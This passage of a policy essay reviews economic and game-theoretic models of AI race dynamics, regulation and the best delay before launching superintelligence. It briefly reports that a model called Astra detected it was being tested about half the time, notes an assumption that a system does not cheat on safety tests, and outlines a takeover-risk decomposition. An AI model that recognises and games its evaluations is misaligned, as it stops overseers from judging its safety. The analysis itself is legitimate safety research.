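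*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026), an essay by a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the most useful numbers. In its hypothetical example, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50 percent risk of extinction and otherwise shapes the world order. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60 percent. If both go slowly, the risk is 10 percent and the world order is a compromise. Extinction has a value of 0 and the country's favourite world order a value of 1. If the rival goes slowly, rushing is worth 0.5 and going slowly is worth 0.9 times the value of the compromise, so the country should also go slowly if it values the compromise at more than about 0.56. If the rival rushes, the country would rather build superintelligence first.

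It is then an equilibrium for both sides to wait, and also for both to rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. A temporary rule might be enough in a stag hunt, because neither side gains by rushing once it trusts the other to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rule has to last as long as the danger, because each side wants to cheat for as long as the race continues.

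Rivals still need some way to check on each other before they trust each other. Carlsmith also concedes that a single rival who thinks the danger is imaginary can undermine mutual restraint, since that rival will rush whatever the others do. Restraining such a rival would require enforcing a rule, not just agreeing on one.

There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

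The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no difference. The rival's behaviour mattered more. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the rival had made one. Evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, because race position was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The participants were volunteers playing a short game, and executives with billions at stake may behave differently. Still, the result supports the claim that carelessness spreads, and it should make supporters of liability less confident that larger private penalties would be enough.

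### When a common rule helps the racers

Forcing everyone to be careful does not always improve outcomes, even where careful developers lose. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) worked out when it does. In their model, two teams race through many rounds towards a large prize. A careful team pays for safety work and moves at speed 1. A reckless team skips it and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it has a setback and loses everything it has earned. Over time, teams copy whatever behaviour earns most.

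When the prize is close, it outweighs anything the teams earn along the way. Two teams share the prize whether both are careful or both are reckless, but reckless teams reach it *s* times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Two careful teams therefore earn more than two reckless ones when *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

The teams' eventual behavior also depends on races between a careful team and a reckless one, which the reckless team wins outright unless it has a setback. Suppose a team is equally likely to face either kind of rival. Per unit of time, a careful team gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless team gets *s*(1 − *p*) times the prize against a careful rival and half that against a reckless one. Caution therefore spreads only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

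If recklessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are about 33 and 78 percent. With a prize worth 100 per unit of time to a team that wins at normal speed, the average earnings are:

| Chance of a setback | Each of two careful teams | Each of two reckless teams | A reckless team against a careful one | Effect of making both teams careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Lowers earnings |
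| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Raises earnings |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | None, since caution spreads anyway |

Han and colleagues call the three cases the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. A safety rule raises welfare only in the dilemma zone, where the risk is between 33 and 78 percent in this example. This zone grows with the number of teams, because one reckless team is enough to beat all the careful ones. If the prize is very far away, caution tends to spread without a rule. Where the risk is small, encouraging teams to take more of it raises welfare in the model.

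The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe in surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan is 5 to 10 percent, well inside the innovation zone. This is a weaker argument against regulating than it looks, because Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average earnings of the developers. In the first row of the table, two reckless teams together earn 20 more than two careful ones, so an expected loss of more than 20 to anyone else would make the careful teams better overall. In a catastrophe, nearly all the victims would be outside the companies. The lower boundary is therefore a poor guide to regulating extinction risk, though it is a reasonable warning about rules for products that mainly hurt their makers when they fail.

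The model also assumes that a team gains speed simply by skipping safety work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each company limited resources to divide between speed and safety. In the paper's model, more companies mean more total speed and a more dangerous result. Up to a critical number of companies, each expects to gain from the arrival of human-level AI. Beyond that number, each expects to lose but races anyway, because a disaster would hit it even if it dropped out.

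The number of competing companies also determines what happens when a government limits resources such as computing power. Giving each company fewer resources always delays the AI's expected arrival. It also makes the AI safer when there are many companies, but can make it more dangerous when there are few. UChicago Harris (2026), the university's policy school, explains that extra resources can let companies in a small market devote more to safety as well as to capability. A treaty that caps computing power might therefore delay AI but leave the permitted developers with less to devote to safety. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain, though that would also give a few companies a protected market.

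### Turning time into safety

Slowing down has two opposite effects in Gan's model. Each extra month lets safety researchers learn more before the next advance, but it also adds a month of exposure to existing dangerous systems. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But if safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would increase the risk, and even a regulator who cared only about safety would want to go faster.

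So the argument depends heavily on *safety productivity*, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. Gan inferred a figure for this from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. The project judged that outside risk assessments, with a government cap on the risk, would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan applied that judgement to a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve the same reduction.

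A sceptic can reasonably doubt that a delay would be so productive. Companies might use it to improve models they are not allowed to release, as Musk expects. Human safety researchers are few and slow, so Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do much of the research. This research requires access to capable models and plenty of computing power, so a halt that also stopped it would waste much of the delay. Rather than one long pause, Carlsmith prefers safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability and that developers have a real chance of meeting.

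Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of a worldwide halt, would rather use the time to make human researchers more intelligent. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on biological changes. People who agree that AI development should slow down can therefore disagree by many years about how long the slowdown should last, because they want to use the time for different things.

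Developers may also respond to better safety research by taking more risk. In Gan's model, if safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same pace. But they would increase the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

### From the argument to the law

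The rule in the argument applies to the right companies, sets the right standard and works as intended. Real laws may not.

One example is Laufer and colleagues' backfiring game between a developer and an adapter. For illustration, suppose each unit of safety brings in 8 units of revenue, which the two companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 2 units, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Total safety is then 4, and each company earns 12.

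Now a law requires the adapter to reach 3.5. The developer can leave all the work to the adapter, which still makes a small profit. Safety falls to 3.5, while the developer's profit rises to 14 and the adapter's falls below 2. A much stricter rule on the adapter alone could raise safety, but the developer would still leave it most of the work.

If the law instead requires the developer to reach 3 and the adapter to bring the product to 6, safety rises to 6 and each company earns 15. Neither would do this alone, because the other would receive half of the extra revenue. Laws that cover only particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, are therefore more likely to backfire than laws that also bind the original developer.

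How a government pays inspectors can matter as much as what they inspect. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private regulators that AI companies would have to use. If the government pays regulators only when they catch a company behaving unsafely, the good ones lose their income, because companies behave well in front of them and there is nothing to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator unless it misses something it should have caught. Even then, regulators may slow down harmless projects when the risk is low. The outside auditors in the FRONTIER Act and the independent testers in Amodei's plan would raise the same question of who pays them, and for what.

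A law can also leave the cause of the race in place. Gan applied the three-company model to the voluntary accord that Trump and the major companies signed in September 2026. If Congress made the accord's controls and audits binding, companies could still go as fast as they liked. If the audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the risk in the model would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the companies would also race faster. With a common limit on capability research as well, it would fall to about 4 percent.

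Supporters can reply that these are objections to bad rules, and that the same models can be used to find better ones. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks safety rules are bound to fail, but it is less convincing to someone who doubts that legislatures will choose the better rules, since a model of AI companies can't establish how legislatures behave.

### Carlsmith's case for being able to slow down

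Carlsmith argues that governments and companies should make themselves able to slow AI down, in case they learn that safety requires it. He calls this "building the brakes", and it is a more modest proposal than an immediate pause. He is addressing people who accept that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only if it slows down, rather than those who think losing control of AI is a fantasy. He says that anyone who accepts this but opposes any serious restraint is saying "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

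That is a powerful reply to people who simply say that restraint is unrealistic. It does not show that restraint is worth it overall, because restraint may make things worse in some scenarios, as Carlsmith concedes in a footnote. The scenarios where restraint helps have to be weighed against those where it does harm.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about rules within one country than about international ones, though still fairly pessimistic overall. Governments already solve problems that private companies can't solve by acting separately, and a company that risks killing everyone should have to make at least as detailed a safety case as a nuclear plant operator does. A neutral third party could check that case without building AI or passing the company's secrets to competitors.

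A neutral party is much harder to find between rival countries. An American company might have to show its most valuable methods to an international body whose staff could pass them to China. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but researchers who are finding ways to do more with fewer chips are much harder to detect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate's uncertainty range is 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth could take anywhere from about one and a half to four years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, although AI researchers could speed it up again. Carlsmith thinks international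 limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years, but doubts they could hold for decades.

Carlsmith also concedes much to opponents of restraint. He worries most that international restraint would concentrate power. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian countries, and a clumsy policy could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Capabilities might build up during a slowdown and then arrive faster than society could adapt. Delay also postpones the benefits of safe AI and leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer, so Carlsmith criticises advocates who would lift a pause only after something close to proof of safety.

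Despite all this, Carlsmith thinks restraint deserves serious effort, though he doesn't think safety researchers should abandon technical work to campaign for a ban. Building the ability to restrain AI development is easier to defend than restraining it today. But building that ability has drawbacks too, because officials would need legal powers, registers of chips and trained inspectors before an emergency, and those institutions would exist even if the emergency never came.

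### What the models prove, and the inputs nobody has measured

In the race models, companies that all want to avoid a disaster can still race towards one. A common rule can leave all of them better off, but a rule can also reduce welfare or even safety. These results hold for imaginary companies, and which of them applies to real ones depends on several unknown quantities.

One assumption is how much being first is worth. Gan chose the value that made the model's companies put half of their computing power into capability research, rather than estimating it from market data. With that value, the chance of catastrophe in the race is 75 percent. It would be 49 percent if being first were worth half as much and 81 percent if it were worth twice as much. So the model's finding that the race comes mostly from competition for the prize is partly a result of how Gan set it up.

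The danger of racing at full speed is just as uncertain. Gan also tried a danger of 25 percent instead of 75, and a common rule then reduced the risk to about 4 percent. If the danger is below about 12 percent, the companies in the model don't race at the assumed speed, however valuable being first is. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are below 12 percent, but the surveys don't assume a full-speed race, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

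Researchers could measure some of the other inputs. For example, a regulator could find out how much time companies save by skipping safety work. If a project takes seven and a half months with safety work and six months without it, skipping it makes a company 1.25 times as fast, and the dilemma zone in Han and colleagues' model runs from a 20 to a 73 percent chance of a setback. Sales records might show how much customers reward an early release. But neither measurement would show how likely a catastrophe is or how much safety research lowers that chance, and the case for restraint depends most on these two numbers.

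## When a delay is worth its cost

Even a regulator who knew how likely a catastrophe is and how quickly safety research lowers that chance would have to decide how long to wait. Waiting has downsides, as Carlsmith concedes. About 170,000 people die every day, and some who die during a delay might have lived if advanced AI had cured their diseases sooner. Dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics also remain during a delay.

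Several economists and philosophers have built models that weigh these downsides of delay against the safety it adds. With the same initial chance of catastrophe, the best delay is decades in some models and months in others.

### Binder's rule

Binder proposed one of the simplest models in 2021, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In this model, humanity faces a yearly risk of extinction from causes other than superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and a one-off risk when someone launches a superintelligence. A successful launch ends the yearly risk, and safety work makes the launch less dangerous over time.

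Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a proportion larger than the yearly background risk. The best time to launch is when the two are equal. If the launch risk falls by a fraction *g* each year and the yearly background risk is *h*, this happens when the launch risk has dropped to about *h*/(*g* + *h*).

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, while the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting one year cuts the launch risk to 18 percent, so the chance of a successful launch rises from 80 to 82 percent. This proportional gain of 2.5 percent far exceeds the 0.1 percent background risk, so waiting is clearly better. After 29 years the launch risk is about 0.9 percent, and the proportional gain from waiting another year would be slightly smaller than the background risk. Humanity's overall chance of avoiding both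 dangers is then about 96 percent, compared with 80 percent with an immediate launch.

If the background hazard is 1 percent a year instead, the best delay is only 8 years, and launching then still carries a risk of almost 9 percent. A government that fears for its own survival more than for humanity's could therefore want to launch much earlier than is best for everyone else.

If safety work achieves nothing, the rule oddly favours launching superintelligence immediately, even when the launch would probably kill everyone. This is because the rule counts only whether humanity finally reaches safety, and any steady background hazard would eventually kill everyone anyway. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity could expect about a thousand more years without superintelligence, but those years have no value in the model.

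### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive today. Most of them will die of something other than human extinction, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, the only choice is between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

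(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97 percent.

The cut-off depends heavily on how many years of life success would add. If it added only 20, the cut-off would be 33 percent. The cut-off also depends on how many people get the treatment. If only one person in a thousand received it and everyone else lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy would rise only to about 41.4 years, and the cut-off would be about 3 percent.

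Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Let *m*₀ be the yearly hazard of death before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful one, 1/1,400. If the launch risk starts at *p*₀ and declines at a continuous rate *r*, the delay that gives the longest expected life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

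If the launch risk is again 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best delay is eight months, after which the launch carries a risk of nearly 19 percent. Binder's rule gave a delay of 29 years for this case. Almost all of the difference comes from replacing a 0.1 percent yearly chance of human extinction with a 2.5 percent yearly chance that a given living person dies.

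Some people care less about years of life that are further away. A discount rate of 3 percent a year makes 1,400 years worth about 33 years today, and 40 years worth about 18. The prize is then less than twice as valuable as an ordinary life, instead of 35 times, and the 97 percent cut-off falls to 44 percent. Discounting also lengthens many of the best delays:

| Launch risk now | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay without discounting | Best delay with 3% discounting |
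|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |

Discounting hardly matters when safety research is fast, because the risk drops before much time has passed. But if research is slow, a modest change in how much people value the distant future can shift the best choice from no delay to a delay of decades.

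Discounting can also shorten the best delay if life after a successful launch is much better, because impatient people want the better life sooner. For example, with a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life afterwards is longer but no better. If life is both longer and twice as good, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

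Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years gradually lose value. With life twice as good and a 3 percent discount rate, the delay in the same case lengthens from 6.7 to 8.4 years, after which the launch still goes ahead despite about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

People who use this method can also prefer different launch dates. With no discounting and the same 50 percent risk falling by a tenth each year, the formula gives a delay of about four months for someone who expects to live ten more years, and nearly 13 years for someone who expects to live 60 more. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

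### Waiting at the end, and testing

The delays discussed so far are based on the assumption that safety research proceeds at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could study that system and use it in their work. He therefore favours building such a system quickly, then pausing before releasing it widely. The Sanders and Casar bill would instead stop developers from building one.

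In one version, launch risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that. A launch risk of 50 percent would fall to about 35 percent after 3.6 months and 26 percent after 16 months. Another five years would lower it only to 20 percent. The best pause in this case lasts 16 months, until the fast progress ends.

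In Bostrom's other cases, many pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 16 months or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumed progress slows. Nobody has measured when progress would slow, so these lengths are illustrations rather than estimates.

The same assumption can make it worth hurrying. Suppose the system is ten years away, the launch risk is 50 percent and safety research in the meantime would cut that risk by 5 percent a year. If people could build the system now, the best plan in the model would be to build it and then wait 16 months before launching it. The plan would be terrible if the burst of safety progress never came. Carlsmith's hope that AI systems will do much of the safety research gives some reason to expect that burst, but a regulator could not check this before giving up the ten years of earlier research.

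The best length for a pause also depends on ordinary death rates. If medicine cut them to those of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch of superintelligence, the best pause would lengthen from 16 months to 6.3 years for a launch risk of 50 percent, and from 6.3 to 18 years for a risk of 80 percent. A rule that stopped superintelligence but let narrower medical AI continue might therefore make the delay less harmful. Bostrom doubts that such AI would reduce deaths quickly, partly because new treatments must go through long trials.

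Tests let people decide when to launch as they learn about the risk, instead of fixing a date in advance. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows whether the launch risk starts at 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a further fifth, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, but a very dangerous system would fail repeatedly.

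Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by 0.06 to 3.6 percent. In one scenario it lengthened the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another it shortened the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rose slightly. So a regulator with good tests might sometimes approve a system sooner than a regulator without them. Bostrom adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. He also assumes in the model that the system does not cheat on the tests.

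### Objections to counting only the living

All of Bostrom's models count only people who already exist, so the loss from extinction is the rest of those people's lives and excludes the generations who would have followed. Bostrom is open about this and leaves the perspective that includes future generations for later work. He also notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile for future generations if they reduce the risk of extinction.

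The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks the restriction lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion while disowning it. He also objects that the models measure people's well-being rather than what they want. He suspects most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence.

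Readers raised similar objections in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch. He accepted that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis. He said he saw considering only living people's interests as one part of a reasonable moral view, not the whole of it. He added that working out the consequences for people's interests does not settle who should make the decision.

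The last point is a fair answer to the charge that the models leave out consent, since patients also need to know the odds before they agree to surgery. It doesn't answer the objection about preferences. If people don't want the gamble, the average number of years it would give them is a poor guide to what they would choose.

Another reader objected to the 97 percent figure by imagining a treatment that gives 3 percent of people 1,400 years of life and kills everyone else. Average life expectancy would be the same as in Bostrom's gamble, and the survivors could at least have descendants, yet almost everyone would find the treatment monstrous. Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The figure is only the level of risk below which life expectancy rises, and his later models add other considerations. He also argued that killing people by lottery may be wrong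 in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not.

This reply deals with the 97 percent figure, but under the later models, launching is still acceptable in many cases at a risk of around 20 percent. The reader's comparison applies to those cases too.

The same reader raised the most informative objection, by calculating what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the case where the best delay was eight months, they would wait 11 years. Their life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent. So Bostrom's case for hurrying depends on giving future people almost no weight, not just less weight than the living.

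If the best delay in a model is three years today, it will be two years next year, because a year of safety research lowers the launch risk. This answers the reader's objection that the best delay would still be three years next year, and so on forever. A real pause might still drag on for political reasons, and Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong.

### Waiting in order to learn

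A delay can also give people time to find out whether a technology is dangerous, even if it doesn't make the technology safer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming.

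In one worked example, people initially put the chance of a disaster at 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, their estimate falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If a disaster happened, half of the industries that had adopted the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times what they produce.

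If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the best plan takes about 40 years to switch every industry to the new one. If the new one grows by 3.8 percent, the best plan takes almost 60 years. The formula behind these results implies that no industry should switch for roughly the first 18 years in the first case and the first 9 years in the second.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes being stuck with it more harmful. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short wait sacrifices relatively little. Companies left alone would adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each industry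 could correct this.

The case for going slowly depends on how people learn about the technology. In the model, they learn just as quickly whether every industry uses it or none does. If they could learn only by using it, as Thierer believes they mostly do, a complete halt would teach them nothing. Trying AI in a few industries where people can easily reverse mistakes would then make more sense than either a halt or a rush. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or add to the danger, and they leave the question open.

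The disaster in the model also differs from extinction, because people survive it, keep producing, and change course where they can. The model is therefore a better guide to cyberattacks or disinformation than to losing control of a superintelligence.

### How much risk wealth is worth

The economist Charles Jones considers a different tradeoff in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which Houlden (2024) explains for non-economists in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. While AI is switched on, the economy grows unusually fast, but each year carries some risk of extinction. Once people switch it off, growth and the extra risk both stop. They have to decide in advance how long to leave it on.

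Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Suppose AI adds 10 percent a year to income and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that people today value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. For simplicity, we judge each plan only by the chance of survival and the income people end up with.

For the same growth rate and yearly risk of extinction, how long it is best to run AI depends on how much extra income adds to well-being. If every doubling of income adds the same amount, the best plan is to run AI for 40 years, which makes people about 55 times richer if they survive a 33 percent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the best plan is to switch it off after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and have run a risk of about 4 percent.

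This is because well-being has a ceiling in the second case. With these numbers, even unlimited wealth could raise well-being by only a sixth, so no amount of wealth could justify a one-off extinction risk above about 14 percent. Longer lives could justify more risk, because a second century of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the first. According to Bostrom, Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces death rates.

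Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion by similar reasoning. The "p(doom)" in their title is the probability that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment. They break it into four steps: AI that can do all valuable work arrives (*p*₁), it takes over the important decisions (*p*₂), and either its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃) or they begin well but go wrong later and nobody can correct them (*p*₄). This gives

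p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If each step has a probability of one half, p(doom) is about 19 percent, and the chance of an enormously rich world run by well-behaved AI is about 6 percent. Another illustration assumes that AI is certain to arrive and 80 percent likely to take over, with a 10 percent chance of each kind of failure. There, p(doom) is about 15 percent, but the chance of the rich world is 65 percent. Someone deciding whether to accept the risk would need both numbers, but public arguments usually mention only p(doom).

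Growiec and Prettner find that a realistically risk-averse planner who wants the best for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce p(doom). The planner might prefer not to develop this kind of AI at all if the risk of extinction could not be eliminated. That preference reverses only if well-being can rise without limit, because a rich enough future can then outweigh almost any danger. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety.

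Two other assumptions favour caution. The planner values consumption and humanity's survival but gives no weight to longer individual lives, which Bostrom's results depend on. Growiec and Prettner also assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over decisions, because people would make them too slowly. If people could keep control and still get most of the benefits, the planner would not have to choose between safety and wealth.

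### Growing out of danger

The most direct economic argument against slowing down is that it might prolong a dangerous period. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument about technology in general in a 2020 paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, which he later developed with Philip Trammell. In their theory, people spend more on safety as they get richer, because another holiday or a bigger house matters less to them compared with staying alive. Humanity may now be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. If so, faster growth would bring the safer period closer, even if it raised the risk in the short run.

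Suppose the dangerous period lasts until average income is four times what it is now, and that the risk of extinction is 0.5 percent a year until then. At 2 percent growth, the period lasts 70 years and the total risk is about 30 percent. At 4 percent growth, it lasts 35 years and the total risk is about 16 percent. But if doubling the growth rate also doubles the yearly risk, the total risk is about 30 percent again.

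So the argument works when the danger comes mainly from how long people live with a given technology, but not when it comes from how fast they introduce new ones. Many supporters of AI rules fear fast introduction because a rushed launch leaves less time to check each new system. They could accept Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument for the economy as a whole and still want to slow the few AI projects that create most of the hazard. Combining the two is harder if those projects are also the main source of growth.

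### What decides each verdict

The models make different assumptions about whose welfare counts, the dangers people face without advanced AI, and the benefits of waiting. Changing one assumption in any of the models can reverse or drastically change its recommendation.

| Model | Whose welfare counts | Background risk | What waiting buys | Assumption that flips the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
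| Binder | Humanity, judged by whether it survives | Extinction from other causes | A safer launch | A background hazard of 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 cuts the delay from 29 years to 8 |
| Bostrom | People alive today | Ordinary death, 2.5 percent a year | A safer launch | Giving up a tenth of life expectancy for future people lengthens the delay from 8 months to 11 years |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Present and future consumers | None | Evidence about whether a disaster is coming | If people learn only by using AI, a halt teaches nothing |
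| Jones | Present and future consumers | None in the simplest version | Less exposure to AI, but also less growth | If extra income loses value slowly, AI should run for 40 years instead of 4.5 |
| Growiec and Prettner | Humanity's consumption and survival | None | A chance to make AI safe first | If well-being has no ceiling, a rich future can outweigh the risk |
| Aschenbrenner and Trammell | Present and future people | A hazard that rises with technology and later falls with wealth | More years in the dangerous period | If the yearly hazard rises as fast as growth does, speed gains nothing |

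Several of these assumptions are about values, so better forecasts of AI risk would not settle them. Two people who agree on a 20 percent launch risk and on how fast research will reduce it can still disagree by almost three decades about when to launch.

Bostrom's shortest delays seem a poor basis for public policy, because governments and parents give some weight to people not yet born, and even a modest weight lengthens the optimal delay from months to years. Delays of many decades are also hard to justify without strong confidence that safety research will keep progressing and that the background hazard is low. Between these extremes, the models provide good reason to value a delay by the safety work done during it rather than by its length.

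They also describe the best choice for a single planner who controls the date. A real regulator may face companies or countries that continue regardless, so Gan's model, which includes competing companies, is closer to the problem a law on pacing would have to solve.

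## What limits on catastrophe risk can be guaranteed

Binder's and Bostrom's timing rules are useful only to someone who knows how quickly safety research lowers the risk. A regulator has to write a rule before anyone knows that. It could rely on its best guess or look for a guarantee that would hold even if the guess is wrong.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent without a rule. A rule that slows development would cut it to 5 percent if safety research works, but would raise it to 25 percent if the research achieves nothing, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer. A regulator who is 90 percent confident in the research expects a risk of 7 percent with the rule, well below the 20 percent without it. But the regulator can guarantee only that the risk will not exceed 25 percent, which is higher than the risk without a rule. If new evidence ruled out the bad case,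 the expected risk would fall only from 7 to 5 percent, while the guaranteed limit would fall from 25 to 5 percent.

### Four ways to pace the frontier

The AI Futures Project is a research group that forecasts AI progress. In August 2026, its paper *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options for an American law.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. A more lasting option is to set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all of that safety research, including the code. A company that secretly used the safety share to make its models more capable would then be giving the results to its rivals, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research.

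Another option is an age limit, under which companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last option is a cap on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and each company would have to stay below a set limit, for example a 1 percent existential risk per month. The group thinks a cap would be the best option if the government ran it well, because it rewards companies for making AI safer, not just for delaying it. In November the AI Futures Project followed up with a concrete proposal for pacing AI by reallocating computing power.

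The 1 percent figure comes from the example that Gan's race model also drew on, in which a cap reduces the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Racing through the most dangerous period would take 18 months. Spread over that time and three companies, a 40 percent risk comes to just under 1 percent per company per month. The AI Futures Project admits that this is an enormous risk to allow. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the accident would be far worse than a plane crash.

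The proposal would apply the cap to a weighted average of the assessors' estimates, so it would limit expected risk without guaranteeing that the true risk is below the cap. Suppose one assessor puts a company's risk at 0.1 percent a month and another at 1.9 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1 percent. But if the second assessor is right, the company has a 44 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 30 months. A regulator who wanted a guarantee would have to apply the cap to the highest estimate that nobody could rule out.

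Assessors do not yet produce such estimates. The AI Futures Project notes that a voluntary risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives no probabilities. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could detect about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A cap on risk would have given the government a reason to intervene, but only if the law also specified what happens when assessors don't know whether a model is safe.

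### How danger builds up in Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both that the hazard will never exceed a cap and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

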